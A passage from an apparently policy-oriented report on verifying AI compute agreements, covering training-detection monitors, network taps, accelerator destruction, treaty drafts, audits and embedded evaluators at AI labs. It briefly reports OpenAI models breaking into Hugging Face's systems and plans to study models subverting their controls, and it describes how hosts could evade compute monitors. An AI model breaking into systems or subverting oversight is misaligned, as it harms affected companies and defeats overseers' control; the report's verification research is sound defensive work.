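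Kimpson therefore tried a different approach that Scher and Thiergart had outlined. The monitor learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. From 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

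The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle time. At that rate, monitors on all 70,000 accelerators at the imaginary site would raise about 190,000 false alarms a day. Even a correct alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so a harmless new program could trigger one.

A host could also corrupt the recordings of declared work that the monitor learns from. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and raised no extra alarms. Inspectors therefore need assurance that the host runs only declared work during the recording. They should later run some known training to check that the monitor detects it. This training should run alongside inference on the same accelerator, because the corrupted monitor still detected nearly all training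 that ran alone.

Kimpson used one small model on one accelerator and did not let the cheating side adapt to the monitor. The results are promising for a cluster with a few predictable services, but a cloud company that runs thousands of customers' programs would have far more to record.

The host has reason to be careful with fast probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's architecture and weights from physical emissions such as magnetic fields. Their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, so the agreed list could exclude faster probes. A mock inspection could test how much the slower readings reveal.

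### One meter for a whole site

Inspectors are more likely to get access to a site's main power supply than to the cables of each accelerator. Training can show up there as a regular rise and fall in power use, about once a second, because the accelerators draw a lot of power while they calculate together and less while they exchange results. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that power use during inference varies less regularly because it depends on user demand.

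*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the host was not hiding them, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute samples. The power meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Cooling water changes temperature too slowly to show the rhythm, so inspectors can use heat readings to check the meter's total but not to replace the meter.

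Making the amount of work vary widely from one training step to the next was the only one of eight ways to hide the rhythm that worked well. It hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale tests, a host using this method needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

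These figures come from a model, not a real data center. Large batteries could flatten the power draw and hide the rhythm, and other machinery with a regular cycle could produce a similar one. The researchers did not test cases where training made up less than 20 percent of the load. If the host trained on 10,000 of its 70,000 accelerators, training's share would be about 14 percent, so inspectors would want a meter on each data hall.

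A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the host controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 accelerators showing that a meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. If inspectors can re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, that figure falls to 5.9 percent.

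If the 5.9 percent figure held for the imaginary site's accelerators, it would leave room for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ hidden operations a year, more than the 10²⁶ threshold. Power readings are therefore more useful for choosing which machines to investigate than for proving that a site stayed under a limit.

### Traffic volume

Inspectors could measure how much data crosses each cable without reading it. This works best on cables between groups of accelerators, where ordinary training sends far more data than answering users' questions does. The operator would therefore need to explain a steady, heavy flow between groups that supposedly serve separate users.

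A low traffic reading is less informative, because methods such as DiLoCo exchange data only occasionally and a large enough group of machines can train by itself. Sharing the readings would also reveal how demand for the host's services changes during the day, though the host could reveal less by reporting only whether traffic exceeded an agreed limit.

### Cankaya's design for network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya proposes a way to use taps without showing inspectors the data, and to add them to existing data centers without new AI chips. The process has two stages. The first runs continuously:

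1. The two sides enclose a group of servers so that data can enter or leave only through monitored cables.
2. A tap on each cable turns the passing data into short fingerprints, using a hash function like the one described for job logs.
3. The fingerprints leave through an optical fiber that splits the light between the host and the inspectors. The host recalculates them from its own copy of the data to check that the tap has sent nothing else.
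4. The host keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and lists the work that it says each set of fingerprints represents.

The second stage takes place when inspectors want to check a sample:

1. They choose fingerprints at random and send the request through a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The host puts the matching data into a sealed room with at least three computers from different suppliers. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the third.
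3. Each computer checks the data against the fingerprints, re-runs the declared work and compares the result with the recorded output.
4. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict. If they disagree, they release nothing and the two sides investigate.

The parts that both sides must trust are simple, such as a fiber splitter made of two strands of glass fused together, which they can examine under a microscope. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The trusted computers can also pass the heavy arithmetic to ordinary accelerators without revealing the answer the host claimed, so an accelerator that the host had tampered with could not simply copy it.

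The re-run must reproduce the original output exactly, or honest work could produce a mismatch between the computers. AI calculations round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine handles together. Cankaya proposes that the host record these details, and has reproduced the rounding in software for a model with 4 billion weights.

The taps are useless if data can bypass them, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second but not to eliminate them. A malicious computer in the sealed room could also leak one bit each time it caused a disagreement, so the two sides would need to limit how many faults they tolerate.

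Taps on outside cables are better for checking inference than training, because a large training run sends most of its data between servers inside the enclosure. To check training, the two sides must either enclose the whole cluster or tap its much faster internal links. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for others to criticize. Open questions include how to install the taps securely and whether a host can account for all the ordinary traffic that leaves its servers.

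### From drawings to prototypes

Some of these parts are now in development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 accelerators. The pilot uses a statistical check called DiFR, which tolerates small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. Both H200 power studies used data from Amodo's hardware, so their results are less independent than results from two separate laboratories would be.

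Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with instruments for adversarial tests. A government-funded team controls the test plan and will publish failures as well as successes. Such a test would provide better evidence than a demonstration by the instruments' builders.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the fingerprints. The first uses confidential computing, a feature of some current accelerators that lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. The second adds new equipment to the network, much as Cankaya does. Both methods then send encrypted data to a neutral data center that the two sides build and guard together, where computers check whether the work followed the rules.

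Confidential computing could start sooner because the chips already exist. Cankaya objects that rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial chipmaker to resist pressure from its own government, which is a serious problem if the chipmaker and the host are in the same country. Network equipment avoids this problem because it can use older, simpler chips that both sides help to make. Harack and colleagues estimate that this equipment might take only several months of focused work, but they also say that the cost and difficulty of installing it at scale are unknown. They suggest using both methods, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the other.

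The proposals also differ on where to check the data. A single neutral site is easier to guard than a sealed room in every data center, but the host must send its secrets off-site in encrypted form. Many AI companies would probably prefer the sealed room for their model weights.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A host could use one to prove that a certain model produced a certain answer while keeping the model's weights secret. Inspectors would not need a trusted room or a computer that handles the host's data.

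The main obstacle is the computation required. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 word fragments through a model with 13 billion weights. Three thousand such proofs would give a 95 percent chance of catching a host that falsifies one record in a thousand. They would take one A100 about 28 days, or 100 of them about seven hours. A large company could afford that, though leading models may be much larger.

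Proving training would take more computation than proving inference, because each training step also includes a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Most current proof systems also require the host to publish the model's architecture, which may be secret. And a proof covers only the work the host declares. A host could prove all of that work and still run a secret calculation on other machines, so inspectors would still need taps or meters.

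### Is it enough to check that a site only runs inference?

Some researchers want to start with the simple claim that a cluster does only inference. Amodo lists it among the claims that verification tools could support. Inference is easier to check than training because the monitored groups can be smaller, the outside traffic is modest and the answers are short enough to re-run.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that fairly simple measures could make such a claim hard to break. One is to wipe the accelerators' memory every few minutes, before the host can copy out a partly trained model. Another is to re-run outputs so thoroughly that hidden data could take up less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing capacity. The essay estimates that either measure would probably make training with current methods infeasible, and that developers would need at least a year to find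 a way around it, assuming AI systems do not greatly speed up that research.

Inference can be part of training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, stresses that computing power for inference may serve outside users or feed a more complex training program inside the company. Suppose a cluster answers ten million mathematics problems with an approved model. Every answer passes the re-run, and the host then uses the correct ones to train a new model at another site. The instruments would correctly show that the cluster had done only inference, even though its output was used for training.

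Cankaya also doubts that measuring the split between training and inference would stop covert development, and would instead collect enough evidence to identify each calculation and its purpose. Inspectors would learn more, but more of the host's secrets would pass through the audit room. Measuring only the split makes most sense under an agreement that stops large-scale training everywhere, because the host would then need a secret site to train on the inference outputs. If the host may still train elsewhere, inspectors also need to know where those outputs go.

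### What inspectors could bring with them

Inspectors could carry current probes and a fast power meter to a short inspection. If 10,000 of the site's 70,000 accelerators were training, 20 probes placed at random would have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one. But the host could pause the run during the visit, and staff would have to open servers to attach the probes. A meter on the main supply would be less disruptive, and a full day of readings would fit within the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a challenge inspection.

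The monitor that learns declared work needs more preparation. Kimpson found that a monitor that learned from short recordings from a single day raised false alarms on 29 percent of the same work on other days. Inspectors would therefore need recordings from several earlier days, made under supervision.

Taps must be installed before the work that inspectors want to check begins, because they cannot fingerprint earlier traffic. Re-running and cryptographic proofs also need to be set up beforehand if inspectors want assurance that the host has not left anything out. On a first visit, inspectors could still ask the host to re-run a few declared jobs on a sealed server, but the host would have chosen which records existed. For a mock inspection, the organizers could install taps on one small group of servers several weeks ahead and let the inspectors draw their samples from that period.

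## How would inspectors verify that accelerators are idle, moved or destroyed?

Inspectors don't need to identify the type of work a cluster does if its accelerators do no work. An agreement might therefore require a host to switch accelerators off, move them to a site that inspectors already watch, or destroy them. A host can restart an idle accelerator in minutes and return a moved one within days, but it must make or buy a replacement for a destroyed one.

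No government has published procedures for verifying that accelerators are idle, moved or destroyed. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit.

### Four ways to idle a site

The simplest way to idle a site is to shut the servers down in software. A server that stays plugged in usually keeps a small management computer running, so staff can turn it back on from another building. The host could instead disconnect the power, remove the parts that join racks into a cluster, or let inspectors seal the racks.

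The table gives rough, illustrative restart times for a site with 1,000 racks of 72 accelerators and 50 workers on eight-hour days.

| Method | What the host must do to restart | Time for the whole site | What inspectors could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software shutdown | Send a command | Under an hour | Rising power and heat |
| Power cables removed from every rack | Refit them, at ten minutes a rack | About three and a half hours | Rising power and heat; broken seals; workers on camera |
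| Switches and network cables removed | Bring back the parts and connect almost 200,000 cables, at five minutes each | About six weeks | Deliveries; workers on camera |
| Rack doors sealed, power left on | Send a command | Under an hour | Rising power and heat, but no broken seals |

The host can start the servers without touching a seal on the rack door, so inspectors should seal the disconnected power supply as well. Even with the network removed, each rack keeps its own fast internal links and could still reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 months.

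A stronger method would be to remove a hard-to-replace part of the main power supply, such as a large transformer, and store it under locks held by both sides. A new one can take more than a year to arrive, but an honest host could quickly get its own back if the agreement ended. The building would still need a small supply for lights, cameras and alarms. If that supply were limited to 1 megawatt, it could run at most about 770 H100s, which would need 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

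### How soon inspectors must notice a restart

If all 70,000 accelerators at the imaginary site restarted, they would need 41 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but ten hours to reach 10²⁴. Weekly visits would be frequent enough to catch a run to the higher threshold before it finished, but the host might complete a run to the lower one and copy the model days before inspectors found the broken seals.

The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. At the imaginary site, inspectors who took that long could arrive two hours too late. The draft's rule for switched-off accelerators is stricter and requires inspectors in person, or another approved method, to verify continually that they stay off.

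Power meters are much better for verifying that accelerators are idle than for counting accelerators in use. Idle machines can go undetected at a working site, but a low reading is what inspectors would expect at a site the host has declared idle. Suppose the site uses 500 kilowatts for lights, pumps and alarms. Restarting one rack that draws 100 kilowatts would raise the total by 20 percent, and a separate meter on each data hall would show the change even more clearly. The meter could send a signed reading every minute, and inspectors could treat a missing reading as an alarm. The host would reveal little, because the accelerators would be doing no work.

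A dishonest host might bypass the power meter with a generator or a hidden cable, but running accelerators would still warm the cooling water leaving the hall. During a visit, inspectors could also use a thermal camera to look for a warm rack among cold ones. The two sides could set the camera to a low resolution to avoid revealing the hardware's design.

Inspectors can use satellite images to check a site without the host's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with what companies announced, and finds inconsistencies. Those sites were growing, so the study did not test whether satellites can confirm a shutdown. Satellites may also miss a partial restart, because 10,000 accelerators are near the limit of what they can reliably detect. That many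 accelerators could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

### Following one shipment

Under the draft treaty, countries would physically move clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger, monitored data centers. Suppose a company must move 100 servers, each holding eight H100s. An illustrative procedure could run as follows:

1. **List.** The host submits the model and serial number of every server and accelerator. Under the draft, it must also wait for approval before moving anything.
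2. **Test.** While the servers are still running, inspectors use attestation to check each accelerator's digital signature.
3. **Tag.** Staff turn the servers off and remove the storage drives, which the host ships separately. Inspectors then spread glitter glue across a seam of each case and photograph the pattern.
4. **Seal.** Staff pack the servers into crates. Inspectors seal the crates and stay with them until the truck leaves.
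5. **Transport.** Inspectors travel with the truck, or seal its doors and track its route.
6. **Arrival.** Other inspectors count the crates and compare every seal and tag with the photographs.
7. **Reconciliation.** Once staff have installed the servers, inspectors repeat the signature check on all 800 accelerators and compare the results with the list.

The last step uses a simple sum:

missing accelerators = number listed − number that arrived − documented losses.

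If a road accident wrecks one server in a shipment of 800 accelerators, 792 arrive and the host must account for the other eight. The draft's rule on broken chips would require the host to hand over the wreckage, so a police report would not be enough.

The host could replace real servers with dummies before the inspectors arrive, but the test would expose them. It could also swap the servers between the test and the tagging, so inspectors must keep them in sight during those minutes. In transit, someone could open a case and remove the accelerators, leaving the case and its serial number intact. The glue across the seam protects against this, but a sticker on the outside does not.

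The riskiest period is while the servers are unplugged. Accelerators cannot sign anything without power, so inspectors must rely on tags, seals and visual checks. They should therefore test every accelerator on arrival. Checking a signature takes little time, and even a sample would have to be large. If the host had swapped five of the 100 servers, inspectors would have to test 45 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

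The CWC has a similar chain of custody for chemical weapons on their way to destruction. Part IV(A) of its Verification Annex requires the host to notify the inspection team leader in writing at least four hours before each shipment leaves a store. The notice gives the expected departure and arrival times, the types and quantities of weapons, and whether any carry inspectors' tags. Inspectors check the inventory of each shipment before destruction begins. At the end of a destruction phase, they count what left the store and what remains there.

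The draft treaty has a similar chain, but its emergency exception is a weak point. In an emergency, a country may move accelerators first and report it "as soon as practicable". This is reasonable in a fire, but a host could also use the exception to move servers before anyone had tagged them. An AI agreement could require the host to film emergency moves and keep the servers switched off until inspectors had tested them.

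### What has to break

Destroying an accelerator is useful only if nobody can repair it afterward. An accelerator consists of one or more processor chips and several stacks of fast memory, mounted in a package on a circuit board. Snapping the board would not be enough, because a skilled repair shop could move the package to another board. Drilling one hole might destroy the processor but leave usable memory, which only a few companies make. The draft treaty prohibits salvaging or reselling parts without special permission. The safest method would be to shred the whole package into fragments smaller than an agreed size.

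Inspectors must also confirm that the shredder receives real, working accelerators. If an agreement requires a host to destroy 10,000 accelerators, the host could feed in 10,000 replicas or dead boards and keep the working ones. Field Test 34 showed that fakes easily pass as real when inspectors see only the outside.

On an illustrative destruction line, staff would first plug in a server to show that it works, and inspectors would check the accelerators' signatures and time a short calculation. The server would then travel a few meters to the shredder in full view of both sides. If each server took ten minutes, ten lines working eight hours a day could destroy all 8,750 of the imaginary site's eight-accelerator servers in about 18 days.

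Accelerators that no longer work cannot pass such a test, so inspectors could X-ray them or open a random sample, and count them separately from the working ones. They would then compare both totals with the last verified count, because monitoring the destruction line would not detect accelerators that never reach it.

The host will want to erase its data before anything leaves the data hall, because switching a server off does not clear its storage drives. Those drives may hold the only records of past training runs, so the two sides should first copy the job logs and lock the copies away under both sides' seals. Staff can then remove and erase the drives, and inspectors can run the working test from a blank drive that both sides have checked. The host can shred the old drives, since the agreement limits only accelerators.

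After these steps, the host has few secrets left to protect, except perhaps the design of a custom chip. The host could cover such a chip during the test, and the shredder would destroy the design along with the hardware.

### Treaty procedures and commercial certificates

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" change to a chemical and an irreversible change to the munition that carried it. A country may choose its own method, but it may not dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. It must use a designated facility, where inspectors may be present throughout the active phase of destruction. They verify the type and quantity of weapons, the destruction process, the end products and the mutilation of metal parts.

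Strategic arms treaties dealt with objects larger than accelerators. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, set an elimination procedure for each type of missile, launcher and bomber. The United States, for example, cut B-52 bombers into pieces and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them. START I did not require either country to destroy its nuclear warheads. An AI agreement that counted demolished data halls would have a similar gap, because the accelerators could still be intact elsewhere.

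Companies already pay recyclers to destroy old computers and issue certificates that typically list the serial numbers, the method and the date. Companies use these certificates mainly as assurance that nobody will recover their data, and no rival state watches the work. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million for failing to protect customer data. It had hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to retire thousands of drives and servers, and some ended up on an auction website.

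| | CWC | START I | Commercial certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | International inspectors on site | The other country's inspectors or satellites | Usually the recycler |
| What they check | Identity, quantity, process and remains | Agreed cuts or demolition | Serial numbers and method |
| Main difficulty for accelerators | Long preparation | Items too small to see from space | Little independence from the owner |

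The CWC is the best model for verifying that accelerators are destroyed, though its timetable is too slow. The OPCW must draft an inspection plan at least 270 days before a destruction facility starts work, and the treaty gave countries ten years to destroy their most dangerous weapons. They had to destroy 1 percent within three years, 20 percent within five and 45 percent within seven. These stages were partly meant to keep every country equally secure while the stockpiles shrank. Two AI rivals would want the same protection, but their stages would have to last weeks, because accelerators lose much of their value within a few years.

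### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft treaty would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. Each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of its chips and their connections. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters would still own their chips after the move but would use them remotely.

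The 120-day deadline seems unrealistic given the draft's own schedule. Under that schedule, monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. An honest government could therefore miss the deadline because it had not found every small cluster in its universities and start-ups.

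Once the chips are in declared facilities, countries must accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used. The methods may include inspectors, cameras, power readings, reruns of declared work and devices that can switch chips off remotely. Military and other sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. If the available methods cannot show that a site is following the rules, its AI hardware must stay off.

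A country may leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over its large clusters or permanently disable them under supervision. The draft acknowledges that this requirement goes beyond the precedents it identifies. The clause is one of the weakest in the draft, because a government that has decided to race for a stronger AI model would have little reason to comply. The draft mentions a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Few governments would welcome a switch that a rival could use by mistake or during a crisis.

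### If governments agreed to a pause today

Today's accelerators lack the security needed for reliable remote monitoring. According to the draft, inspectors would therefore have to stay on site, or the chips would have to remain off, until better technology was ready. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Harack and colleagues allow a few years for special-purpose hardware. A pause agreed today could not wait that long, so it would depend on shutdowns and inspectors at known sites, with satellites helping to look for others.

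*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, also argues that governments need no new technology, but its plan relies less on shutdowns. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Inspectors would also compare chipmakers' sales records with declared sites, and check satellite pictures and electricity use. The essay argues that this would not leave AI companies' secrets much more exposed than they are today, because states can already steal them.

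This plan could detect subtler violations than a power meter can, such as banned research at a site that is allowed to keep running. But it gives up most of the protection that managed access is supposed to provide. A company that fears its secrets might be stolen is unlikely to accept a plan that is certain to disclose them, and its government may object for the same reason. A shutdown avoids this dispute because inspectors can verify it without reading anything on the machines. However, it also stops the permitted work, including medical research and services people use every day.

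### Stranded value, hidden chips and new production

The draft treaty puts the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 70,000 H100s would cost about $2.2 billion. If they have a useful life of four years, each idle year wastes roughly $550 million, not counting lost revenue or the cost of empty buildings. The US government would have to compensate owners if it took their chips for public use. The draft also suggests that governments could buy chips or subsidize electricity for owners who move them.

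Verification would probably cost much less than idling the hardware. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate for Plan A, a US-Chinese agreement proposed by the research group AI Futures Project. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and the checks might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. The high cost of idling is a good reason to develop instruments that would let permitted work continue.

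Cost is also one reason to keep accelerators instead of destroying them. The draft considers destruction, which would force a country that broke the agreement to rebuild its supply of chips, slowly and conspicuously. It argues that countries can track the chips and verify their use, so the extra delay is not clearly worth the loss. Destruction looks more attractive if the other side would need weeks to respond to a restart and the training threshold is low.

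Idling and destruction don't affect accelerators that inspectors don't know about. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Some of these may sit in ordinary data centers that China could declare, but inspectors could not find them from the manufacturers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If that figure applied to the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count, about 300,000 would remain hidden. About 3,000 of those, or 1 percent, could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten days.

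New production could also cancel out verified destruction. A host could shred 70,000 old accelerators in front of inspectors and install 70,000 faster ones the next month. The draft would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, halt production wherever tracking is not feasible, and allow an annual limit on output. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete halt feasible because so few factories make the essential parts, though only two of the eight proposals they compared include production limits. Without such a limit, a destruction certificate shows that old accelerators are gone, but not whether the host's total capacity has fallen.

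## Can commercial data center audits serve as a precedent?

Large data center operators already let outside auditors in every year because customers want evidence that the buildings and systems are secure. These auditors enter guarded rooms and read confidential records, usually without seeing any customer's data. A host that accepts such audits will find it harder to argue that no outsider can safely enter. But a rival state would ask different questions, and the company being audited usually hires the auditors.

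### What a SOC 2 report attests

SOC 2 is a reporting format from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The audited company describes its system and asserts that its controls meet published criteria. A control is a safeguard, such as requiring a manager's approval before anyone receives a badge. An accounting firm then gives its opinion on the description and the controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

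The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and the company decides which of the others to add. It also decides what the "system" includes. A company that rents space in someone else's data center may leave the landlord's controls out of the report, so a customer who wants to know about the building's controls needs the landlord's report too.

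On site, auditors might watch guards check badges, look at the cameras and sample entries from the access log. Under AICPA standards, they can't rely on staff's answers alone and must also observe the control, examine documents or repeat the procedure themselves. The standards don't set a sample size, so auditors use their judgment, and firms commonly test a few dozen cases of a control that operates many times a day.

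If auditors checked 25 badge requests from the past year and 10 percent of all requests lacked approval, they would have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one unapproved request, which is good enough to expose a sloppy procedure. The same sample size would be much less effective against a deliberate violation. If 20 of the 1,000 racks at the imaginary site were false and inspectors checked 25, they would have only a 40 percent chance of picking at least one false rack.

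The company pays the accounting firm, which must be independent of it. The AICPA restricts the full report to the company, its customers and others who know enough to understand it, and companies usually ask readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A shorter version, SOC 3, leaves out the detailed tests so that the company can publish it.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. A certificate states that a company's management system meets the standard within a named scope, such as the operation of certain data centers. It does not guarantee that any particular building is secure. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, 14 of them physical, and the company must explain why it leaves any out.

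The company pays a certification body to review its documents and then visit. The certificate lasts three years, with a check at least once a year. The company can show the certificate to anyone and keep the detailed findings private.

In its rules for organizations with many similar sites, the International Accreditation Forum suggests that auditors visit about the square root of the total number of sites on the first audit and choose at least a quarter of those at random. If a company has 25 data centers, auditors might therefore visit five. This is sensible if all 25 follow the same procedures, but it could miss a secret training run at one site, which would leave no sign at the others.

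### Card readers and switched hardware

The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, comes closer to checking hardware. Its rules on physical access require companies to authorize and escort visitors, give them badges that expire, and keep the visitor log for at least three months. Companies must also use cameras or entry controls to monitor sensitive areas where they hold card data.

The payment card security standard requires shops to list each card reader's model, location and serial number, and to inspect the readers periodically for tampering or substitution. Criminals swap real readers for copies that steal card numbers, so the standard covers the same kind of substitution that US prosecutors allege in the dummy server case. But the shop's own staff inspect the readers, and the shop wants to catch the thief, whereas the host of an arms-control inspection may have switched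 the hardware itself.

### A bank's right to enter

A customer who relies on SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 is limited to what the audit covered. Banks in the European Union have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If a bank uses a cloud provider for a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor. They may copy relevant documents on site, and the provider must cooperate fully.

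This goes well beyond what cloud companies used to offer. Amazon's cloud business, for example, said in its compliance documents that it refused data center tours because they would give a stranger physical access to many customers' equipment. It offered an independent auditor's report instead.

Individual visits by every bank would also burden the provider. If 100 banks each sent a team for one week a year, the provider would host about two teams at any given time. A 2024 regulation that supplements DORA therefore allows pooled audits, in which several customers share one team. European banks and insurers had already audited cloud companies this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. The regulation also lets banks use certificates and the provider's own audit reports, but they may not rely on these alone over time. They must keep the right to request a wider scope and to carry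 out their own audit.

One clause in Article 30 resembles managed access. It gives the parties the right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. Suppose a bank's auditors want to examine a server that also holds a hospital's records. The provider could propose that an independent auditor test the relevant safeguard and report the result to the bank without showing it the server.

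| | DORA clause | Managed access under the CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for limiting access | Other clients' rights | National security, or secrets unrelated to chemical weapons |
| Who decides on the limit | Both sides, by agreement | Largely the host, after negotiation |
| What must replace the access | Another form of assurance that both accept | Every reasonable effort to resolve the concern |
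| If the two sides disagree | The full right of access remains, on paper | The inspectors report the shortfall |

DORA's rule is stronger for the inspecting side because the provider cannot refuse access first and choose the substitute afterward. But DORA's grounds for restricting access are too narrow for an AI agreement, since they do not cover the provider's own designs. A facility agreement could combine the Chemical Weapons Convention's wider grounds with DORA's requirement that both sides accept the substitute.

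DORA also lets EU supervisors inspect providers they designate as critical. In November 2025 they named 19, including the European arms of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Inspectors may enter a provider's premises and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They normally give reasonable notice but may arrive without it if a warning would make the inspection ineffective. A provider that does not comply can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover.

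These powers are the best legal precedent for a short-notice inspection of a commercial data center. Outside the EU, however, supervisors may inspect only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object. Rival states would need a treaty that gives this consent in advance to inspect each other's data centers.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since 2026, some AI companies have admitted outside evaluators to their offices. These evaluators study model behavior and company safeguards rather than count accelerators, but they get much closer to the company's main secrets than an auditor who checks badge access does.

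*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two visits. In March, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal AI agents. The visitor found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

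On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

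For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

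METR could therefore publish an unwelcome judgment, but readers have to trust its account of most of the evidence. Many will, because METR has a reputation to protect. A government that receives a similar report on a rival's data center would want to know which instruments and records the verdict was based on, even if it could not see the readings.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on November 16. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with protocols that include a secure on-site workspace, a dispute process and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans for a team of six to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's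 internal tests for problems such as deception, and says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their controls | Quality of internal alignment tests |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
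| Limit on publication | No company veto | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

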